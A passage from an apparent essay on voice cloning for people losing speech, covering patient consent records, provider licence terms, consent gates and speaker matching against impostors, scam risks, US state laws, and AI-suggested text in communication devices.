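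Several researchers have proposed a compromise. Bruns and Winkler suggest that donors could give broad consent, be told about each study and withdraw if they dislike one. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* contains a similar proposal, in which patients could withdraw from individual studies through an app. Under the proposal in *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research*, donors would get an email about each new use, with a link to opt out. The researchers knew of nobody who had tried this.

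An opt-out of this kind suits a healthy donor who can easily read and answer email, but not somebody with advanced ALS, who may not have seen the email or may need a relative to open it. Their silence is weak evidence of consent. A new use of a voice clone should not begin until the donor explicitly agrees to it.

A patient need not choose one kind of consent for every use. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* describes donors' ability to switch between kinds of consent depending on the context as a strength of dynamic consent. For a voice clone, broad permission makes sense for the patient's own speech, since nobody should need approval for each sentence they type. For other people, the patient can list the permitted uses and require a new request for anything else.

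### Whether the patient can really refuse

ALS leaves people with poor options, but they can still consent voluntarily, just as someone with a tumour can consent to surgery. A clinic can make it easier to refuse. Patients can hardly say no to a voice clone if they believe the alternative is silence. If the clinic has already set up a speech device with a generic voice, they can refuse the clone and still talk, though without the likeness of their own voice. The therapist should therefore promise the device first and discuss the voice afterwards. Patients can also use both kinds of voice. According to the MND Association, some use their banked voice with family and a clearer generic one in noisy places, and most devices make it easy to switch.

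Free services put a different kind of pressure on the decision to consent. ElevenLabs' *Impact Program* aims to give one million people with permanent voice loss free access for life. Applicants must first open an account, according to ElevenLabs' *Expanding access*, and registering means accepting the company's terms. Outside Europe, those terms give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use the customer's recordings and voice model to run and improve its services and to develop new products. The company can pass these rights to others, but it promises not to sell the voice by itself without permission.

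The MND Association's *Voice banking services* (2025) lists the same company's clones as free to people with MND, who get a registration code from the association. British patients come under the European terms. The 2024 version of those terms limited the licence to the duration stated in the contract and made it subject to applicable law, so two patients with the same disease and free clone may have given away different rights because of where they live.

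Free access does not make a patient's consent invalid, but a patient with no money may have no other option. Wiertz and Boldt raise this concern about research, where people with resources can choose among studies while others may have to accept whichever one is available. Offering a second affordable service addresses the problem. The MND Association's sheet for professionals describes six voice banking services, one of them free to people with MND, and the association may pay for a voice from another. A British patient who dislikes one company's licence can therefore decline it without losing the chance of a personal voice. Clinics elsewhere should check whether their patients have a similar alternative before describing the free clone as a choice.

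Relatives also affect the decision, sometimes just by being there. One comment in the Boston handout reminds patients that they are "under no obligation" to consult their families. Another patient wanted to keep the clone from a son with mental illness, which would be very hard to explain with the son in the room. But relatives often understand slurred speech better than the therapist does, so a patient who asks them to leave may lose an interpreter. A letter board or keyboard can replace the interpreter for the private part of the conversation, but the hospital's email portal can't, because a relative may be typing the answers. The record should state who was present, who interpreted, and which answers the patient gave alone.

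### Agreement from someone with little speech

A person who cannot talk can still consent if they have a reliable way to answer. *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes eye-tracking devices for yes–no questions, laser pointers worn on glasses or a headband and aimed at a letter board, and computers that speak in response to head or eye movements. It recommends introducing such aids in good time once a patient's worsening speech slows to below 100 words a minute. Consent is also easier to discuss at that stage, because the patient can still ask questions aloud.

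The Boston principles include no method for confirming answers given this way, but a therapist can build a simple one. Suppose a patient looks up for yes and down for no. The therapist first asks questions whose answers they both know, with yes and no equally common and in no obvious order. If the eye movements were random, the chance of getting all *n* right would be (1/2)ⁿ, or 1 in 32 for five questions and 1 in 256 for eight. Mixing the answers also shows when a patient is looking up every time or the eye tracker is badly adjusted.

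This confirms the signal, but the therapist still has to check that the patient understands, using questions about the clone. One question is "If your brother types a sentence, can the clone read it in your voice?", and the right answer is yes. Another is "If you switch off training today, does that undo what the company has already done with your recordings?", and the right answer is no. If the patient answers wrongly, the therapist should explain again, as the first explanation may have been bad. A patient who can spell should also answer something in a few words of their own, such as naming one use of the voice they would hate, because they can't do that just by agreeing with the therapist.

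The therapist then goes through the agreement one permission at a time. The therapist can ask "May Anna use the clone?" and later "Should we stop Anna from using it?" If the patient doesn't give opposite answers, the therapist writes "undecided" and tries again on another day. Every question should allow at least four responses: yes, no, not decided, and "I want to say something else". This may take several short sessions. If the therapist doubts the patient's capacity, a different procedure applies.

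### Permission to train other models

A provider needs a patient's recordings to make the clone, and may also want to use them to train the general speech model that serves all its customers. The patient gains little from the second use. The clone is a separate item that the patient can ask the provider to delete, whereas training spreads the influence of the recordings through a model that the provider will keep. A patient may reasonably agree to one use but not the other, so the provider needs to ask about each separately.

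ElevenLabs says on its help page that, by default, it does not train on enterprise customers' data except as needed to serve them. Other users have to opt out by switching off a setting labelled "Improve the models for everyone", so the default protects a corporation better than a patient with a personal account. Patients can refuse training and still get a clone, but switching the setting off affects only data they submit afterwards, so the right time to do it is after registration and before the first upload. A clinic should not treat a patient who never opened that menu as having consented to training, since nobody told them about it.

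The opt-out may also be narrower than the licence. The licence in the ElevenLabs terms covers both improving services and developing new ones, but in the opt-out clause the company promises only to stop using the customer's content to improve its services. It is unclear whether opting out would also keep the recordings out of new products, so a therapist should not promise that it would.

Sharing a finished voice clone with strangers needs its own permission, separate from permission to create it. An older copy of ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* gives the company's contract with the user as the legal basis for building a voice model, but relies on the user's consent to let other customers generate speech with it through a public voice library.

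Kyutai, an AI laboratory that collects donated voices, warns in its *Privacy Policy* that people who do not want others to reproduce their voice should refuse both public release and the training of its speech models. The warning is marked with a hazard symbol. Kyutai's donors have different aims from patients, but a clinic could warn patients just as plainly by stating what agreeing could lead to next to the consent checkbox.

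Old recordings may include other people's voices, and ElevenLabs requires users to hold all the rights needed to license what they upload. Whoever prepares the recordings should cut out the other voices before uploading them, which will probably also improve the clone.

### A completed consent record

Frank Dubiel is a fictional 58-year-old bus mechanic from Worcester, Massachusetts, who was diagnosed with ALS in August 2026. His speech is slurred, though his family can understand him, and he types with one hand. His record might read as follows.

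| Matter | Frank's answer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 12 November 2026 | Frank spoke and typed. He gave every answer alone with the therapist, then his wife Carol joined them to hear the record read back. |
| Source recordings | Yes | A 2019 union speech and three voicemails, with other voices cut out. |
| Making a voice clone | Yes | One clone, for the tablet and phone that Frank owns. |
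| Frank's own speech | Yes | Any words, with no further permission. |
| Carol typing for him | Yes, with limits | Only when Frank is present and has nodded. Never to a bank or a doctor. |
| Other relatives and carers | No | They may ask Frank, who will answer each request himself. |
| Training the provider's models | No | Frank switched the setting off before the first upload, and the therapist watched him do it. |
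| Public voice library | No | He is worried about scam calls. |
| Software that writes words as Frank | No | This includes a persona replica made by his family. |
| Custodian | Carol | Substitute undecided. He is considering his brother Ray. |
| If Frank cannot decide | Partly decided | Carol may play saved messages. New sentences undecided. |
| After death | Partly decided | Carol and their daughter Nina may play saved messages. New sentences undecided. |
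| Deleting the clone and recordings | Undecided | Frank wants to talk to Nina first. |
| Next review | 11 February 2027 | Earlier if Frank starts to rely on the device, loses the use of his hand, wants a new custodian, or the provider changes its terms. |

Frank's review comes after three months because his speech is already changing. The record gives his reason for refusing the voice library so that Carol will know what worried him if a company later offers some other way to share voices with strangers that the record could not anticipate.

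Until Frank decides the remaining items, taking only steps he can reverse is safer than treating every undecided item as a "no". That means keeping the files, letting nobody generate new speech under an undecided permission, and raising the question again in February. "No" works for new sentences, since Frank can still allow them later. With deletion, "no" would keep the clone indefinitely and "yes" would destroy it, and he has chosen neither. The arrangement suits a delay of a few months, but it would serve Carol badly if Frank died with the line still blank, so the therapist should tell him which blanks matter most.

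Frank, Carol and the hospital each keep a copy. The provider is not a party to the record and may never see it, so at each review the therapist and Frank should open his account and check its settings against the answers. Some answers also depend on the provider's cooperation. Frank can allow Nina to hear saved messages after his death, but this does not oblige a company that offers free access "for life" to keep his account open, so the family should download those messages now.

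## Preventing other people from making or using a voice clone

Frank's consent record guides only the people who have read it. If his 2019 union speech is online, a stranger could take it to a voice cloning company that hasn't read the record. The company's own checks would then determine whether the stranger gets a clone. Most of those checks require the person being cloned to speak, so they can also block a patient who can no longer speak and wants their own voice back.

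### Ticked boxes and spoken phrases

Some companies only ask customers to tick a box saying that they have the right to clone the voice. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six free or cheap cloning services. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. They easily succeeded with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which required only a ticked box or a similar statement. Descript and Resemble AI made the customer speak a specific phrase first.

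A test of one voice on six services is too small to measure how often impostors succeed, but a single success shows that a ticked box won't stop a customer who is willing to lie. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that the safeguards at five of the six services were easy to bypass, so at least one of the two spoken checks must also have been weak.

A spoken consent phrase at least involves the speaker. The provider displays a sentence, the speaker reads it aloud, and speech recognition software compares the words with the text. OpenAI publishes one fixed sentence in each of 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from it. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* requires a new phrase for each attempt, and each phrase expires quickly and works only once. A new phrase is better evidence because nobody can already have a recording of the speaker reading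 it.

The wording also affects what the recording proves. By reading OpenAI's sentence, speakers give OpenAI permission to build a model of their voice, but they don't name the customer who will use it. Microsoft requires speakers to acknowledge that a particular customer will create and use their voice. Neither statement covers who may hear the clone, what it may say or when the permission ends, so a provider that holds one still lacks most of the information in a record like Frank's.

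Speechify's rule took effect on 23 September 2026, when the company stopped accepting a typed name and email address as proof of consent from developers who build on its technology. It gave them less notice than usual because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability. The rule doesn't affect existing clones, so one that a developer made in August with a typed name still works. In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) had complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and to state attorneys general that Speechify relied on little more than a ticked box. The federation had tested the products that Speechify sells directly to the public, and it isn't clear from the new rule for developers whether those have improved.

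### Hugging Face's consent gate

*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, demonstrates a "voice consent gate" and provides free code for it. The gate prevents the cloning model from starting until the speaker has agreed aloud.

A language model writes two short sentences for the speaker to read. One gives consent and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday subject, such as the weather or coffee, and adds vowels and consonants that the consent sentence may lack. Hugging Face recommends recording the speaker live through a microphone instead of accepting an uploaded file. Speech recognition software then checks that the spoken words match the text. If they do, the system builds the clone from that same recording.

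This design is possible because cloning now needs very little audio. The permission can't become separated from the source recording, as it could with Rosie's message bank. A developer can also adapt the code to clone from other recordings the speaker agrees to, or store the consent audio for later use.

Hugging Face acknowledges that synthetic speech might pass as a live reading and get through the gate, and suggests adding checks on where the audio came from and whether it matches the intended speaker. The gate also works only where a developer installs it, and somebody who runs a cloning model on their own computer can leave it out.

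### Matching the speaker

If the customer supplies older recordings, the provider must check that the person who read the phrase is also the person in the recordings. Software compares embeddings of the two, for instance by cosine similarity, and accepts the request if the score is above the provider's threshold. OpenAI and Speechify require a match. ElevenLabs has a spoken check for its "professional" clones, which use more audio than its instant ones. According to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, customers should speak in a similar style to the uploaded audio, and those who use up their attempts must wait 24 hours or ask support for help.

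A match connects the consent to a voice, but it doesn't establish the speaker's name. Matching can also go wrong by accepting an impostor (a false match) or turning away the real speaker (a false refusal). If *I* impostors and *G* genuine users apply, a provider with false-match rate *m* and false-refusal rate *r* should expect to admit *mI* impostors and refuse *rG* genuine users.

In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10,000 requests for voice clones, 200 of them from impostors. With a false-match rate of 1 per cent, it admits 2 impostors and refuses 198. With a false-refusal rate of 5 per cent, it also refuses 490 of the 9,800 genuine users, who make up 71 per cent of the 688 refusals. Genuine users commonly account for most refusals when they greatly outnumber impostors.

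The 1 per cent rate assumes that impostors use their natural voices. If 40 per cent of them pass with synthetic audio, 80 get through, even though the provider's software is just as accurate on human speech. A provider that publishes only its false-match rate for human voices therefore leaves out the rate for synthetic audio, which matters most here. Raising the threshold would keep out a few more impostors, but it would also refuse more genuine users, and it is least effective against audio that closely resembles the target's voice.

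The average false-refusal rate can also be low when the check refuses everyone in a small group. Suppose 100 of the 9,800 genuine users have lost their speech and the check refuses all of them. If it also refuses 390 of the other 9,700 users, or about 4 per cent, the overall rate is still only 5 per cent. Providers should publish a separate rate for people with impaired speech.

Human reviewers can approve genuine users whom the software has refused, but reviews take time and may let impostors in. At ten minutes each, reviewing 688 refusals would take about 115 hours. If reviewers wrongly approved 5 per cent of the 198 impostors among those refused, about 10 would get in, five times as many as the software had admitted. A provider that makes exceptions for patients therefore has to ask for good evidence, or impostors will apply as patients.

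### People who cannot pass a spoken check

Alexis Bogan, a preschool teaching assistant in Rhode Island, had surgery in 2023 for a tumour pressing on her brain stem, and the operation damaged her tongue muscles and vocal cords. *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease* (O'Brien, 2024) describes how her doctors used Voice Engine, an OpenAI cloning system that was not yet public, to recreate her teenage voice from 15 seconds of a school video about making pasta salad. They used such a short clip partly because cooking noises spoiled the rest of the video, and partly to test whether the system could help future patients who had no recording longer than a voicemail. Bogan was soon using the clone about 40 times a day, including at a drive-through coffee shop.

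Bogan could still make herself understood in a quiet room, so she might have managed to read a consent phrase aloud. A speaker match would probably still have wrongly rejected her as an impostor, because her voice after surgery no longer resembled her earlier voice in the video. Ian Barry would have had the same problem with the recording made before his illness, and Frank may have it with his 2019 speech.

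Sarah Ezekiel could not have attempted the phrase. She had communicated by computer for many years by the time Simon Poole cloned her voice from eight seconds of a 1990s home video. *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years* (Rowe, 2025) reports that the clone had her London accent and a slight lisp that she had once hated. A friend from that time could recognise those details, but speaker-matching software would have had no live voice to compare with the tape. Poole had good evidence that Ezekiel wanted the clone, though, because he had asked her for recordings and she wrote back about the samples he sent.

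Jeff Harris, who led work on Voice Engine at OpenAI, told O'Brien that a planned tool to restrict users to their own voices might be "limiting for a patient like Lexi". He thought the company would need trusted relationships, especially with medical providers, to give such patients freer access. OpenAI's current instructions for cloning from a recording limit the service to eligible customers and require the spoken phrase and the speaker match, with no alternative for somebody who cannot speak.

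The rules at xAI, another AI company, are harder to reconcile with its advertising. xAI's *Custom Voices* suggests making personalised voices for people "who have lost the ability to speak", then states that nobody can clone a voice from a pre-existing recording. Those rules would have prevented Bogan and Ezekiel from using the service, though someone who expects to lose their speech could record their voice beforehand.

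### Other evidence of consent

When a person speaks a consent phrase and their voice matches the recording, this shows both that they agree and that the recording is of them. A patient who cannot speak will usually need separate evidence for each.

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A consent statement recorded before the voice changed | That the person agreed, and how they sounded | Few people record one in time, and it cannot contain a phrase that the provider issues later |
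| Answers typed or selected by eye during a video call | That the person is present and agrees now | Somebody off camera may be influencing or operating the device |
| Identity documents | The applicant's name | They don't connect the name to the voice, and the provider receives more sensitive data |
| A clinician's statement | That a professional met the patient and confirmed the answers | The clinician may never have heard the original voice |
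| A statement from somebody who knew the old voice | That the recording is of the patient | A relative may want the clone more than the patient does |

The best pairing for most patients is a clinician, who can use the yes-and-no method described earlier to confirm that the patient agrees, and an old friend or colleague, who can recognize the patient's voice in the recording. Ezekiel's children could not have recognized her voice because they had never heard her speak. The friend may be unnecessary if the patient appears and talks in a video, as Bogan did.

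ElevenLabs already reviews some requests for a professional voice clone (PVC) by hand. Its *Request PVC manual verification* lets a customer submit documents and a written explanation. It doesn't specify which documents are enough, so it's hard for a therapist to prepare a patient's application. A published list would help honest applicants, and the company could still keep its methods for spotting false documents private.

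Charities could also confirm that a patient has consented to a voice clone. The MND Association, for example, provides a code for a free ElevenLabs clone. Either the patient or the professional supporting them can request the code, so having it doesn't show that the patient has consented. The association could ask for a signed consent statement before sending the code.

Vouching can fail if a patient has no regular clinic to sign for them, or if a busy clinician signs without asking the patient alone. Permission that was genuine at first can also lapse. Harris said that OpenAI wanted everyone whose voice it used to be "consenting on an ongoing basis", which a single check at creation cannot ensure. ElevenLabs gives approved patients a free licence for five years, with the option of an extension. The renewal would be a good time to ask for consent again, provided the clone keeps working until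 the patient answers.

### Passwords, devices and storage

Once a voice clone exists, anyone who gets into the account can use it, even if the provider was careful when creating it. Bogan's doctors gave her a custom phone app that only she could use. Restricting access to one person is harder when that person needs a carer to switch on the tablet, position it and fix it when it fails.

Such a patient can still keep separate passwords for the tablet and the provider's account. The carer needs only the tablet password, which lets them make the clone speak in the room, where the patient can hear and object. With the account password, they could make audio files in private, change the sharing settings or delete the voice. If the patient can't enter the account password unaided, someone who isn't a daily carer could keep it, and the consent record should name that person.

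A company that builds an app on another company's cloning service also has to protect its access key. OpenAI has separate permissions for creating and using custom voices, so a developer can let a speech app use voices without letting it create them. It also tells developers to keep the key on a trusted server. xAI restricts each clone to the team that created it, according to its *Custom Voices* documentation. But the key that gives access to the clone also lets its holder download the original recording and take it to another provider.

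Whether a patient can lock out a thief depends on where the voice clone is stored. If it is on the provider's servers, the patient can change the password after somebody steals the tablet, but has to rely on the provider's security. The provider can't access a voice stored only on the device, but anyone who takes the device also gets the voice, and the only copy may be lost if the device breaks. Patients who keep the voice on a device should encrypt the device and keep a locked backup somewhere else.

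Boston Children's Hospital requires encryption and limits access to authorised staff. It has a stricter rule for speech devices that the patient does not own. Clinics and charities lend these devices out, and if a clone is left on one, the next borrower could hear the voice of somebody who has died. The clinic therefore puts a clone on a borrowed device only if the patient or their delegate promises in writing to bring the device back to the clinic when they no longer need it. Staff then remove the clone and restore the built-in voice. The rule applies even if another organisation lent the device. The written plan goes into the patient's medical record.

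The rule works only if the family remembers the promise, perhaps in the week of a funeral. A charity that lent the tablet may also collect it before the family has cleared it. The clinic could reduce both risks by telling the lender about the clone and putting a label on the tablet. Clearing the tablet does not delete the copy on the provider's servers, which the family has to deal with separately.

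### Logs, watermarks and blocked phrases

A log can reveal misuse that a password failed to prevent. If the log for Frank's account shows that somebody generated speech from a computer he doesn't own, he knows to change the password. Brookman recommends that companies also collect customers' names, email addresses and credit card details, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to an account. In the 2025 assessment, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name, an email address or both.

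For someone who talks through a clone, however, a log of the text records everything they say with it, including to their doctor and in bed. Logging only the time, account and device is usually enough to detect an intruder. OpenAI lets some customers use a custom voice in its GPT-Live service without OpenAI retaining the generated speech, although it has to keep the voice itself. Patients should at least have the option of using their clone without the provider keeping what they say.

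A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that software can detect. Consumer Reports wants companies to add one to all the audio they generate, and to offer a tool that recognises audio from their own products. This would help a bank or a court establish that a recording is synthetic. It would not show whether the speaker had authorised it, since Braude's wedding vows and a forged ransom call could carry the same mark. An automatic system that hung up on watermarked audio would hang up on every user of a cloned voice, authorised or not. A mark that also identified the account could distinguish authorised from unauthorised use, but a lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that including user information in a watermark may create privacy problems.

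Blocking particular words is even riskier for patients. Brookman also recommends that cloning tools refuse sexual content and phrases common in scams. Such a filter makes sense for an anonymous customer with a new account, but it would stop a person with no other voice from saying that they had been in an accident and needed money, or from talking intimately to a partner. Providers should exempt verified users of speech devices and rely on account security and investigation of complaints to deal with misuse.

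### Banks and relatives

A patient quoted in the Boston handout had voice identification on all their bank accounts and wanted "rigid control" of the clone to protect their family after their death. Controlling the clone isn't enough, because a stranger could make another from a recording the patient has forgotten. One of Cave and Bloch's interviewees switched off voice identification soon after making a clone, but it's safer to do this beforehand and agree another method with the bank. That method must work for someone who can't talk on the phone, which rules out security questions with spoken answers.

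Relatives are harder to protect. Consumer Reports collected accounts from people who had received calls from what sounded like a grandchild or another relative in trouble. One man with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence was fooled by a caller who sounded like his nephew and knew details about the family. A woman in New York avoided the scam because the caller said "Gramma", while her grandson calls her "Gramma Beth". Nobody confirmed that software had produced these voices, and a frightened listener may mistake an ordinary impersonation for a relative's voice.

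A family that is used to a voice clone can no longer treat an artificial-sounding voice as a warning sign of fraud. Carol expects Frank to sound slightly artificial on the phone, so an odd pause or a flat sentence will not alarm her. She and Frank should agree that she will hang up on any request for money and contact him on a number she already has. Asking a question that only the two of them could answer can also help, if Frank can reply quickly on his device.

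The Consumer Federation of America cites FTC figures of $3.5 billion in reported losses to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. That total includes scams by text and email and by callers using their own voices, and nobody knows what share involves cloned voices.

### The law on replicas of living people

American law on copied voices owes much to disputes about performers. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler pursue a claim against Ford Motor, which had hired a sound-alike for an advertisement after she turned the company down. The court wrote that to impersonate her voice was "to pirate her identity." *Vocal Identity Under Siege by AI Voice Cloning Technologies* (Lee and Sun, 2026) discusses the case and compares three kinds of legal protection: publicity rights, personality rights and data protection. These differ partly in whether a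 claim requires that someone used the claimant's personal data. Ford used no recording of Midler, so a law that protects only her data might not have helped her.

Several states have passed laws that can apply to AI replicas. These laws have different purposes, and they offer the least protection against private, noncommercial use.

According to the IAPP, California's AB 2602 covers contracts that let somebody use a digital replica of a person for work that the person would otherwise have done. The contract must describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. Otherwise it may be unenforceable, unless the person had a lawyer who negotiated clear terms for the replica, or a union whose collective agreement covers replicas. New York has a nearly identical rule, and both laws have applied to new performances since January 2025. A narrator could rely on them if a publisher used a vague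 clause to replace her with a clone, but they would not help a patient whose nephew cloned her voice without asking, because she has no contract with him.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects private individuals as well as celebrities. Anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, is liable even if they aren't advertising anything. Someone who knowingly posted an unauthorised clone online could therefore be liable, but someone who played it only at home probably would not be. The act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices without authorisation. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that Speechify's conduct breaches the act. Speechify's founder started the company to help people with dyslexia, and its products also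 read documents aloud, so a court might well find that unauthorised cloning is not the products' primary purpose.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies when a company collects a voiceprint, a measurement of a voice that can identify a person, regardless of how the company later uses it. The company must get consent first, may not sell the voiceprint and must follow rules on how long it keeps it. People can sue for up to $5,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if those are greater, but since 2024 repeated collection from one person by the same method has counted as a single violation.

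The Illinois law could cover a clone made for private amusement, because it does not require publication or an advertisement. It is unclear whether the embedding inside a cloning system counts as a voiceprint, since it is used to generate speech. The embedding used to match speakers fits the definition more easily because it identifies a person. A provider that adds speaker matching to keep out impostors may therefore take on legal duties that a provider avoids if it only asks users to tick a box. xAI offers voice cloning throughout the United States except in Illinois, so patients there cannot use the service. It does not give a reason.

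Frank lives in Massachusetts and may not be able to use any of these laws. Congress has considered a national right in the NO FAKES Act, and California's AB 1836 covers performers who have died. If somebody uses a clone of Frank to cheat or threaten people, ordinary laws against fraud and impersonation probably apply, as the IAPP says they do to deepfakes in most states. Consumer Reports has asked the FTC to investigate cloning companies with weak safeguards, and says more than 75,000 people signed its petition (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*).

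If Frank's brother-in-law makes Frank's voice clone tell jokes at a barbecue, without charging or fooling anyone, he may not be breaking any law. Frank's best remedy would be to show him the consent record and, if he continues, report him to the provider for cloning a voice without permission.

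## Keeping a person who uses a speech device in charge of the words

Jamie Preece, a Yorkshireman with cerebral palsy, relied for 36 years on other people to interpret his speech and gestures and say his words aloud, and they often changed what he said. In *Making my voice and owning its future*, which he wrote with his partner and two design researchers, he recalls that he might call somebody "a f***ing bastard" and hear a helper report only the gist, that "Jamie doesn't like him".

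When Preece got a speech device, people told him to edit the vocabulary that came with it. He rebuilt the vocabulary from scratch because he wanted the words where he would look for them, and he thinks he might otherwise have given up on the device. He has several pages of swearing and 21 ways to ask for a cup of tea. He says he used to have ideas without words and now has an inner dialogue. A user needs control over which words the device contains as well as over each sentence, and manufacturers can take that control away as easily as helpers can. For example, some devices used to speak a euphemism when the user typed a swear word.

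Preece still wants helpers. His partner, Emma Sullivan, speaks for him in meetings, where looking at her can be quicker than typing. He calls her part of his augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the methods and devices that supplement or replace natural speech.

### Assistance, joint authorship and substitution

Assistance changes how the user produces words but leaves the choice of words to them. For example, a carer might steady the tablet, or a keyboard might make likely letters easier to hit.

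In joint authorship, someone or something else contributes words, but the user can follow the result and reject it. Preece's article is an example. He doesn't read, so his co-authors combined sentences he had already composed with things he said in their discussions. They wrote about a hundred words at a time, read each passage with him and rewrote it until he was satisfied.

Substitution means presenting other people's words as the user's own without giving the user that chance to refuse. The softened insult was substitution because the sentence reached its audience before Preece could object, and he would have needed a helper again to object aloud.

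The same software can support joint authorship for one user but replace another user's authorship. *AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) draws the ethical line between a user who understands a generated message and consciously chooses it, and a user who doesn't understand what the device is producing.

Listeners usually can't tell whether the user chose the words. In ordinary conversation, the person whose voice they hear almost always has, so they have no reason to check. Preece, who shares a stock voice with many of his friends, describes how somebody else in a meeting could get the credit for an idea because they had the same voice. A clone of one person's voice prevents that confusion but makes listeners more likely to attribute a sentence to that person even if someone or something else composed it. If the software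 also supplies a warm or irritated tone, the words will sound even more like something the person meant. The user may then have to answer for a promise, an insult or a reply to a doctor that they never chose.

Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) warn in *It's Complicated* that AI features can also mislead listeners into thinking the software controls the message when the user does. Someone who has spent three minutes on a sentence can then lose the credit for it.

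### From single letters to whole replies

Those three minutes are realistic. A 30-word message takes three minutes at 10 words a minute and 12 seconds at 150, a normal rate for speech. Frisch and colleagues cite a rate of 2 words a minute for some text interfaces, at which the same message would take 15 minutes.

Typing letter by letter gives the user the most control, since they can write anything, including names, passwords and insults. It is also the slowest method, and for some people each letter is hard work. Nomon, a system that people can operate with a single switch, may need several presses to select one character. Users who cannot read usually select stored words or symbols instead, so they depend on whoever chose what to store on the device.

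Word prediction offers likely next words, which the user can ignore. *SmartPredict* (Fried-Oken, Jakobs and Jakobs, 2018) describes a pair of linked apps that also let somebody who knows the user suggest words for the prediction list, while the user keeps control of the message. Sullivan could do this for Preece without overriding him.

With abbreviation expansion, the user types a shortened form, such as the first letter of each word, and a language model works out the sentence. Venugopalan, Seaver and colleagues (2024) report in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* that their system, SpeakFaster, saved 57 per cent more motor actions than traditional prediction. The letters limit what the model can write, but they can fit more than one sentence. For example, "I w t g h" fits both "I want to go home" and "I went to get help". Only the user knows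 which one they meant, although the earlier conversation may show which is more likely.

A language model can also suggest whole replies based on what the other person says. Griffiths and colleagues simulated this with ChatGPT. One side complained about the rain and mentioned a pub crawl, and the software kept up a friendly exchange with no input from a user. In a second simulation, they gave it a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produced chatty remarks about both. If a relative or carer had written that profile, the remarks would reflect that person's idea of her.

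Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, types with a Neuralink brain implant. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports that he used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to draft replies to strangers on the social network X. When readers noticed the polished prose, he confirmed that he had asked Grok to turn text he supplied into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said, according to the media company CAFE. This is a good example of joint authorship, similar to a politician working with a speechwriter, provided Smith read the drafts and could change them.

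People who type slowly have a strong incentive to accept what the software offers. Suppose reading a suggestion takes *r* seconds, typing the message takes *t* seconds, and the suggestion is usable with probability *p*. A user who reads the suggestion first, and types only if it is unusable, needs *r* + (1 − *p*)*t* seconds on average. This is faster than typing straight away if *p* is greater than *r*/*t*. If the user takes nine seconds to read a suggestion and types 10 words a minute, the threshold is 9/180, or 5 per cent, for a 30-word answer and 9/18, or 50 per cent, for "two sugars, please".

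Suggestions can therefore be wrong nine times in ten and still save a slow typist time on long answers. But a long suggestion that is nearly right is hard to refuse, because the user loses three minutes by refusing it.

### What users make of AI suggestions

In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried live suggestions from a language model to extend short replies, answer questions about their lives and ask for help. They believed that generated phrases could save them time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to match their own way of communicating. Language models have improved greatly since then, but better prose doesn't make a phrase match the way a particular person communicates.

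*Why So Serious?* (2024) looked at humour, where timing matters most. Some participants would give up some authorship to get a joke out in time, while others worried about authenticity. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) concludes from this and other work that agency in conversation means taking part on time, keeping authorship and remaining recognisable as oneself. These aims can conflict, because a user who types a whole joke may finish two minutes too late, and having the software write it may save time but make it sound less like them.

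The most detailed recent evidence comes from *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), which describes one man's use of a model trained on his own words. Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade, logged everything he typed in face-to-face conversation for seven months. The team used most of the 19,764 messages to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini for about $120, and he then used the model every day for three months. Whenever he finished a word, the app could show a continuation in faint text after the cursor. He could accept all of it, accept it up to a particular word, or keep typing to make it disappear. He usually shows people his screen instead of using a synthetic voice.

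Weinberg accepted suggested words in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3 per cent. He most often accepted one word, although he once took 55. He accepted all the suggested words in 114 of those messages and only some in the other 39. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without. The team calls the gain marginal, and his speed varied so much between messages that it's hard to know how much the suggestions contributed. On a five-point scale, he rated their helpfulness at 3.61 and his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.94.

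The suggestions helped most when he was explaining something he had explained before. In a mixed Spanish and English account of his research, he typed only 8 of the 25 words. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. At an airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130. His questions there were short and urgent, and suggestions for short messages have to be right very often to be worth reading.

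The model also influenced what he said. It once completed a sentence about a study with "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which he accepted because it was accurate, although he hadn't intended to say it. He came to feel that it steered conversations towards familiar subjects. Weinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which writing assistants biased towards one opinion changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. A user who approves every word may therefore still say or come to believe things they wouldn't have without the model.

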